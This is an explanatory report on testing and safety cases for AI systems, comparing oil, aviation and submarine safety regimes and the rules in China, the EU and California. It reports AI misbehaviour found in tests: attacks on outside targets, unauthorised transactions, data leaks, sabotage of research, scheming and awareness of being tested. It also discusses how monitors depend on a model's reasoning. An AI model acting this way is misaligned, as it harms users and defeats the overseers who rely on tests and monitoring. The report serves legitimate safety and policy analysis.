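Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks. In 73% of the wrong answers, the model failed to see something in a picture. Still, the exam shows how quickly a test can become too easy. The researchers chose the questions in May and June 2026, and by November the best models got nearly all of them right on one try.

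### Keeping the questions secret

Test makers usually keep some questions secret so that models cannot rely on remembered solutions. Google has published only about 20% of Humanity's First Exam, and Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, invites the public to supply new questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a private set of questions that the exam's makers use to check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones.

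There is more evidence that public tests leak than that secret ones stay secret. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI moved to the public part of a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. It found that models had memorized some of that material too, though less of it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI also recommends tests that experts write privately, though it admits these are expensive.

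Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam found the 16 bad answers because they could read the questions. A regulator could ask independent experts to check its questions in confidence, then publish the questions once it had stopped using them. It would also need a way to stop the developer from keeping the questions, since testers usually have to send them to the developer's servers.

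### Changes after the test

An AI system can change within weeks of its release, sometimes without any change to the model's weights, whereas an approved aircraft cabin stays much the same for years. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI added a section on "dots" to its safety report. Dots are always-on agents that run on the same model. Testing an agent on separate tasks may not reveal how it behaves when it runs continuously.

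Instructions also affect behaviour. AISI found that a clearer rule about the internet prevented nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its policy on asking for approval, unauthorised transactions in simulated office work fell from 6.8% to 4.3% of cases, but data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The AI's name can also have an effect. Many businesses give their assistants names of their own, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research in a fictional scenario if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

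Fine-tuning can change a model more deeply. Kutasov and colleagues almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour by training on only 3 million tokens of advice, and a customer's training data could presumably make behaviour worse by as much. Højmark and colleagues changed whether a model kept its promises just by training it on documents about what graders reward. Customers might not notice such a side effect, because they would be checking whether the model had improved at their own task.

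The way people use a system also changes. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulations of its staff's coding tasks and found that the model reasoned about grading and monitoring more than GPT-5.6 had in earlier measurements. It attributed the rise to a shift in the conversations. Results for one version also cannot be assumed to hold for the next. In their first tests, the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had to adjust what they would refuse.

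The obvious remedy is to keep testing after release. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a public page of safety results and promised to update it from time to time (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). Less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it also published the model's results on updated versions of some behaviour tests. Repeat testing is therefore practical, at least for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but publishing new scores doesn't oblige anyone to withdraw a model that does badly.

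OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra in use whenever the model works with tools. This avoids the problem of unrepresentative tests, because the monitoring covers customers' real requests and the model's real actions. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious from the actions alone. Subtler misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake, so the monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning to detect it, and that reasoning has become less informative.

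Monitoring also finds a failure only as it happens or afterwards, which may be too late if the model has helped someone make a biological weapon. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor or recall the copies, so it can act only on the results of tests done before release.

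## What does a safety case for an AI system establish, and how do safety cases fail?

A developer that relies on test results has to explain why the tests resembled real use closely enough and why the testers missed nothing important. In a safety case, the developer writes out that explanation so that a reviewer can look for flaws in it. Oil companies and air forces have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results, and Anthropic published something close to one for its AI models in 2025.

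### A small safety case, taken apart

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is a claim about an outcome, for instance that the risk of a certain harm is below a stated level. The developer has to break this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, give evidence for each, and state the conditions under which the whole argument holds. Showing that it followed a checklist or ran the usual tests isn't enough. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

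Suppose a developer wants to give the public access to a new model hosted on its own servers. The top claim of its safety case is that, over the next year, the model will not meaningfully raise a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. The developer supports this with an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable of causing serious harm. The table lists five sub-claims, with invented evidence for each.

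| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A novice would need help with laboratory problems | Interviews with biologists | Modelled | Some novices may lack only a plan |
| 2. The model can't give that help | It scores 20% on laboratory questions (experts score 50%), and novices do about as well without it in a trial | Measured | Harmless procedures may be a poor substitute for dangerous ones |
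| 3. The testers brought out the model's full ability | Further training raised its score by only two points | Partly measured | Better tools might raise it more, or the model may be holding back |
| 4. Users won't make the model much more capable within a year | Extrapolation from earlier models | Modelled | A new kind of scaffolding could bring a sudden jump |
| 5. Nobody will get hold of the weights | A security expert's opinion | Modelled | A thief or an employee could copy them |

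Only the second sub-claim rests mainly on measurement, and even that result is uncertain. If 5 of 40 novices completed the procedure with the model's help and 4 of another 40 completed it without, the difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −11 to +16. The model may have made no difference, or it may have raised a novice's chance of success from 10% to 26%. A developer who reports "no significant difference" is correct, but a reviewer should ask for a bigger trial.

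All five sub-claims have to be true. If the reviewers are 95% sure of each, and their doubts are unrelated, they can be only 77% sure of all five (0.95⁵). To be 95% sure of the top claim, they would need to be about 99% sure of every sub-claim, including those that rest on opinion.

The developer also needs an argument that connects each piece of evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues found this argument missing from a template that AISI researchers wrote for safety cases about computer attacks. The template used evidence alone to support the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of attack. In the biology example, the developer has to argue that a model scoring 20% on the questions can't guide a novice through a real procedure. A regulator who set a pass mark of 20% would rely on the same argument, but would make it once, in advance, for every developer.

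A safety case establishes only that its top claim follows if its sub-claims and assumptions are true. This is still useful, because a reviewer can see which assumption the top claim depends on most and ask for a test of it.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore oil industry

Companies in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries once demonstrated safety mainly by following detailed design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to question that approach because it did not encourage companies to assess their own hazards thoroughly.

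On 6 July 1988 Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, exploded and burned, killing 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump that day and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know this, and when another pump failed, they started the one with the missing valve. Gas escaped and exploded. The walls nearby could resist fire but not an explosion, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, which fed the fire.

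Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that a government inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster and missed the faults in its system for tracking maintenance work. Cullen thought such inspections too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. He recommended that each operator identify its own major hazards and demonstrate to the regulator that it had controlled them, and regulations made this a legal requirement in 1992.

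An offshore safety case combines measurement and modelling, much as the biology example does. The operator must provide a refuge where the crew can survive a fire for long enough to escape. It can inspect the doors and time a drill, but it can't test the refuge in a real platform fire, so it has to calculate how long the refuge would last.

Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, but this is weaker evidence for safety cases than it seems. Britain had been producing gas offshore for 21 years when the platform exploded. If such disasters still happened at random about once every 21 years, the chance of seeing none in the 33 years since the new rules took effect would be e^(−33/21), or about 21%. Britain also made other changes, including a 1989 equipment requirement of the older kind that pipelines have emergency shut-off valves, so nobody can say how much of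 any improvement came from safety cases.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence difficult to produce. They add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. That opinion is some evidence, but many practitioners write safety cases for a living, which may bias their judgment.

### The Nimrod's safety case

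The Royal Air Force's safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft was wrong about the danger that destroyed one of them. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe. The pipe had already been a fire hazard for decades when the safety case was completed, little more than a year before the accident.

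The *Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what everyone already knew. They rated a fuel leak near the pipe as improbable, although Nimrods leaked fuel regularly. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified while giving its customer the impression it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without examining it properly.

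No single test could have replaced this safety case, because nobody could stage every possible fire in the aircraft. But the air force's records of fuel leaks were a kind of measurement, and anyone who compared them with the word "improbable" would have found the mistake. The people involved had little reason to check. Owners of tall buildings have shown a milder form of the same habit. When the regulator wanted to know whether they had controlled the risk of fire, they described the processes they had followed.

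Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that focused on the dangers, and suggested calling them "risk cases". The defence ministry considered the idea but rejected it. Safety cases remained common. Feakins and colleagues cite a finding that, by 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming the argument.

### Looking for danger or arguing for safety

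Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, thinks that safety cases encourage the mistake the Nimrod team made. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that it is and explain away the evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Engineers who analyse hazards instead search for ways the system could kill someone. Leveson also found that most papers about safety cases offered opinions or advice on preparing them, with hardly any data on whether they worked.

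She admires SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. As she explains in her book *Engineering a Safer World*, the navy certifies a submarine only on facts that come from observations, measurements or tests and that somebody else can verify. It doesn't accept estimates of probability. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not certified under the programme.

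SUBSAFE's record is the best argument for relying on measured evidence in a dangerous industry, but the programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that let it surface after a flood. Naval engineers know what those parts are. An AI developer doesn't have a similarly short and settled list of things that must not fail.

Defenders of safety cases agree that bad ones are dangerous. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written only to justify a decision somebody has already made. They want engineers to identify the hazards before building the system and keep an up-to-date log of what they do about each one. The safety case then reports the results of that long process. Buhl and colleagues rely more on the reviewer, who can spot gaps more easily when the developer has spelled out its reasoning.

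These are good practices, but the Nimrod had both a hazard log and an independent adviser. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who published an early framework for AI safety cases in 2024, suggested a remedy that would answer Leveson more directly. They said reviewers should also read a risk case, by which they meant an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the defence ministry rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. That is a fair point about the term's origin, but it gives little reason not to pay a second team to argue that the system is dangerous.

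Measured tests don't remove the bias either. A developer who hopes for a low score may stop elicitation too early, and Celotex rebuilt its test wall until it passed. A pass mark fixed in advance at least prevents the developer from seeing the result and then deciding it was good enough.

### AI researchers borrow the idea

AISI made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Clymer's team published its proposal that year, as did Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. AISI's researchers have since written templates for particular arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

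Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case from the policies, often called safety frameworks, in which companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, but a safety case concerns one system, and its author must justify the thresholds as well as show that the company respected them. For example, if a model scores just below the 80th-percentile mark that OpenAI uses for biology questions, that score is reassuring under the framework. In a safety case, OpenAI would also have to explain why a model with that score is safe to release.

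Feakins and colleagues, most of whom work on safety engineering at the University of York, think AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method, because they start the safety argument only when a model is ready for release. A developer that started earlier could change the training data to limit what the model learns about weapons, or reject a design that performs better but reasons in a way people can't read. Once the model is trained, limiting what it knows is much harder, and it is too late to reject the design.

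They also criticise an AISI paper by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues for implying that a company's organisation and training culture matter only in safety cases for less capable systems. They suspect instead that the more dangerous a system is, the more it needs a careful organisation around it. The *Nimrod Review* supports them, because most of the failings Haddon-Cave described were those of organisations and the people running them.

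Their criticism of the timing is convincing, but they offer little evidence that the fuller method would make AI systems safer. Their example starts with the goal that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and considers two hazards. One is an ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. The example is illustrative and does not assess a real model.

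A safety case also inherits the problems of testing. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk, the risk left after all reasonable precautions. But these rates were measured in tests, and if the model had also become better at recognising tests, it could scheme more often in use. The developer would then be accepting a risk of unknown size.

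British safety law requires residual risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows an operator to stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. Feakins and colleagues propose applying this principle to AI, because otherwise even a negligible chance of human extinction would count as an infinite risk. The principle works well enough for a refuge on an oil platform, where engineers can compare the price of thicker walls with the number of lives they might save, but it is less helpful for extinction. If the possible loss has no limit, no precaution is disproportionate. If the developer sets a limit, that choice largely determines which precautions the principle requires.

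### Will companies write good safety cases in time?

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published a post called *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. A high-assurance safety case would establish that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, which is much more than reporting that nobody had found a problem. Greenblatt thought this would be too technically difficult if very powerful AI arrived within a few years, and that companies in a race would not pause until they could do it. He also thought that writing safety cases could make developers reason worse about risk, and that they would do better to collect evidence.

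Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the complaint about reasoning but not the one about time, because their method requires more work, and earlier, than the one AI companies now use.

Despite competition, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). But Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk reports, considers the companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

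Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses about the risk and look for evidence for or against them, instead of checking a company's safety case claim by claim. Cotra also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as they can, so that other scientists could reach their own conclusions, rival companies could copy the precautions that work, and the public could see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies they examined. As an evaluator, METR has an interest in a bigger role for evaluators, but public scrutiny of evaluators would expose its own work to criticism too.

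### A correct conclusion from inadequate evidence

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in publishing structured arguments about the risks of its models. It began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a catastrophe. METR and a team inside Anthropic reviewed their work.

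METR has since reviewed several of these reports, usually agreeing with their conclusions but criticising their arguments. In March 2026, it found that some of the reasoning in Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage was weak, and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence about its behaviour (METR, 2026).

Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.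 Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, which consisted partly of opinions. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. This evidence came too late to inform the release decision, so customers would have been the first to find out if the model had been more capable than Anthropic thought.

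### Anthropic's argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had by July 2026. The section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has the structure of a safety case. It rests on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm.
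3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects them in all situations and that nobody has found.
4. Severe misalignment that nobody has found and that appears only in certain situations can be expected to do little harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in certain situations.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered misalignment that affects a model in all situations.
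7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. There is little risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned.

The third claim shows how such an argument can combine evidence to increase confidence. Anthropic supports it with four sources of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each source alone, but "very unlikely" based on all four together. That is reasonable if the four sources could not all be wrong for the same reason, but a model that recognises tests could undermine several of them at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

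*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written the day after the report was published, compares the 186-page report with its predecessor. Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It had also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and retrospectively raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If a safety case assumes that a safeguard is working, somebody needs to keep checking that it is. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had begun to get nearly everything right on its best tests of that ability.

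### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment of the eight claims. The three reviewers based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the document and described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or stop its publication, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions.

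The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were much less persuaded by Anthropic's safeguards or by the training meant to give the models good aims. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the first of the eight claims, and it is fragile because that claim is an inability argument, which weakens as models become more capable.

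Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This may be their most serious criticism, because a rating of "low" is informative only if a dangerous model would have received a different one. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and every safe model gets a "low" rating. If a dangerous model would also get that rating 80% of the time, the rating should lower their estimate only to about 8%, compared with about 0.6% if a dangerous model would get it 5% of the time.

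The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not change their view of the overall risk, which depended mainly on what the models could do, but Anthropic will have to rely more on monitoring as its models improve.

### Evidence that the public can't check

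Anthropic gave METR much better access for its next review, in November, sharing a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research, which has to be estimated, so two competent organisations could look at similar evidence and disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

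Anthropic could remove confidential information from this review too, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that it mattered a good deal, reporting that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it because it could help other developers move faster, which is a real danger but also something Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

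Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for much of what it concluded. They would also have to take the tester's word for the result of a secret test, but they could at least ask whether the score was above or below the pass mark. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

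## What do laws in force require before an AI system is released?

Neither California nor the US federal government requires developers of general-purpose AI models to pass a test before release. California's law on frontier AI also leaves outside reviews optional. METR, for example, could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed. China has published numerical pass marks for chatbots, while the European Union requires the makers of some AI systems to set their own.

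The table sorts the main rules by the kind of evidence they use and by whether they rely on a fixed pass mark or a judgement. The European rules for high-risk systems are law but don't apply until December 2027.

| Rule | Evidence and decision | Who tests | Pass mark | If the system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national standard for chatbots | Measured, fixed | The developer | 90% acceptable answers | The developer reports that it does not comply |
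| China's filing procedure | Measured, judged | The regulator | None published | The developer changes the model and tries again |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Measured, fixed by the developer | Usually the developer | Chosen in advance for each system | The developer may not sell it |
| EU rules for the most capable models | Measured and modelled, judged | The developer | Criteria chosen by the developer | More safeguards, and possibly a recall |
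| California's frontier AI law | Measured and modelled, judged | The developer | None | No automatic consequence |
| American testing agreements | Measured, judged | The government | None announced | No automatic consequence |
| UN rule for automated lane-keeping | Measured, fixed, with an audit | An approved test body | Avoid certain collisions | No approval |

None of these rules lets a calculated figure decide by itself, as England's energy calculation can for a new home.

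### China's three question banks

Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The government's rules contain no pass marks, but TC260, a committee of the national standards body, set them in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A full national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), uses the same pass marks and took effect on 1 November 2025.

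The developer has to write three banks of questions and test its model on a random sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

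An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting people to overthrow the state to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for services in fields such as medicine and finance. The developer needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the others, which makes 1,130 questions. The developer chooses the subjects of the remaining questions.

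People check one sample of at least 1,000 answers, and software checks another. At least 90% of the answers in each sample must be acceptable for the model to pass.

The two refusal tests keep a model from looking safe by doing very little, a problem that OpenAI's behaviour tests raised. A Chinese chatbot that refused every question would score 100% on the second question bank but fail the third. The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether and has to answer those questions acceptably.

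The standard also defines model-generated content, which is what gets tested, as the model's output before anything else has processed it. A developer therefore can't make a failing model pass by adding a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards.

China also requires checks on training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the developer must check a sample, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items from the training data, of which 96% must be clean, and software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean. England similarly regulated components when it banned combustible materials from the walls of tall buildings, but it stopped accepting tests of the whole wall, while China requires tests of both the training data and the finished system.

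### What the Chinese test leaves out

The test's main weakness is that developers write their own questions. The standard sets the number and subjects of the questions but not their difficulty, so two models could both score 92% on question banks when one bank is much harder than the other. Developers must update the banks at least once a month, which makes old answers less useful but also makes scores harder to compare over time.

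The standard suggests that developers improve a model using a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, and then test it again. It doesn't require them to keep those questions out of the final test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases similar to those in the test could bring a model's score close to perfect without improving its behaviour in separate audits.

China's security standard for generative AI content does not require anyone to try to trick the model. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous analyst, pointed out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft relied on plain questions and answers, so a model could pass and still give way to a jailbreak. Under the final version, developers are to monitor for malicious inputs once the service is running, but the pass marks are still based on answers to the question banks.

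The test also omits the most serious dangers. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of these. The draft national standard dropped the passage, and the final list of 31 risks doesn't mention these dangers. A developer could therefore meet every pass mark without asking its model any questions about making a virus. The test mainly checks content, and political content gets the most attention.

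### Who decides in China

Under the 2024 document, the developer can run the tests itself or hire an outside agency. According to Bit Wise, people in the industry said that practically everyone did their own testing. The developer sends the results to the regulator when it files the service. If the tests were done in-house, the developer's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for legal compliance must all sign the report.

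Under those rules, missing a pass mark did not automatically stop a release. If a service met only some of the requirements, the report's conclusion was supposed to be that it "partially" met them. The company could argue that a different measure was just as safe, or explain how it planned to comply later. The 2025 standard is stricter about individual items, because an item complies only if the developer obtains all the expected results. But it is formally a recommended standard, so companies have no direct legal duty to follow it.

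In China, the regulator makes the real decision after running its own tests. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. Before the release, the company gives officials test accounts. If they dislike the model's answers, the company trains it further and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. No company formally fails, but the process can go on for a long time. Officials have not published what they test, though everyone interviewed expected content to matter most.

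Angela Huyue Zhang has described this process as little more than registration, while Matt Sheehan thinks regulators turned it into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for chatbots open to the public. NetEase, a technology company that helps others comply, said provincial offices often wanted better scores than the standard required. It advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to aim for a 97% refusal rate instead of 95%.

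A model must meet China's published pass marks, but officials can still hold back one that does. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* counts 988 successful filings by 30 June 2026, up from 190 in August 2024, plus 598 registered applications that run on a model already filed. Because the government publishes only the successes, outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether officials have become more lenient.

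### European developers choose their own thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk based on its use. For example, a program that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a lift is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to test such a system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

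This is a measured test with a pass mark fixed in advance, but the law doesn't set the mark. The maker of the recruitment program might decide that it must agree with experienced recruiters in 90% of cases and that its selection rates for men and women may differ by no more than two percentage points. Another company could choose 80% and five points. English builders' airtightness targets, by contrast, were subject to a legal maximum. The same article requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't define acceptable.

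Technical standards could provide common figures, but their slow progress was one reason for postponing the rules. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists the new dates. Rules for systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as the recruitment program, will apply from 2 December 2027, more than a year later than planned. Rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028. A recruitment program on the market by the first date will have to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it later, which gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid substantial changes.

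Most providers will also judge their own compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, only some systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Among stand-alone systems, the main example is biometrics, such as face recognition, when the provider has not fully applied the official standards or none exist. The provider can usually choose its assessor, as manufacturers chose and paid the BRE. For face recognition used by the police or immigration services, a public authority is the assessor.

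Orrick explains that under the amended Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will have sole authority over most systems that a developer builds on its own model. It will also be responsible for their conformity assessments, with some exceptions. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry similarly recommended that a public body assess construction products.

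The Act partly addresses how long a pass should last by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification. When a system keeps learning after its sale, changes in its performance do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them in the original assessment. This suits a program that adjusts to new data within known limits. It would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because further training can change behaviour that nobody thought to describe.

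From 2 December 2026, the amended Act also bans the sale of AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly create such images because it lacks reasonable safeguards. An inspector could check this by trying to make the system produce them, as a tester does with a jailbreak. But the law doesn't say how many attempts to make or how many must fail, so someone must still judge what is reasonable.

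### The European report on each frontier model

General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", meaning that its failures or misuse could harm society on a large scale. The developer of such a model must evaluate it and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts for the Commission, describes one way to comply, but signing it does not prove compliance.

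The code asks for something close to a safety case. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a signatory must:

1. identify the systemic risks of the model;
2. evaluate the model, then model and estimate each risk;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has specified;
4. add safeguards and repeat the process if they are not;
5. send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

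The second step combines measured and modelled evidence, and the third is a judgement by the developer. The criteria must include tiers of risk, with a general description of the safeguards needed at each one. The company must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier that any of its models has reached. Asking for criteria addresses a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' safety policies, but each company still chooses the level under the code.

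*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that the report must describe how the developer wants the model to behave, including the topics it should refuse. A regulator could compare that description with the model's behaviour in tests without first deciding what every model ought to do.

The code also accounts for scaffolding better than a test of the bare model would. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says an assessment should consider the software people may build the model into and the computing power they can use to run it. A company needs to do a full assessment before the first release and again after certain changes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard went far beyond industry practice at the time.

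The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, and its strongest powers apply afterward. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for new models, while models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. They can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request more safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

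A recall would come too late for a model whose weights are public. Evaluating such a model is useful only before release, when the law relies on the developer to do it.

Proper supervision requires people who can find the weak step in a long technical argument. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit as actively as Britain's AISI had. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 developers, and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the computing threshold. England's building regulator has received safety cases faster than its assessors could deal with them.

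### What American states make developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, focuses on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of those risks and the role outside evaluators played. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

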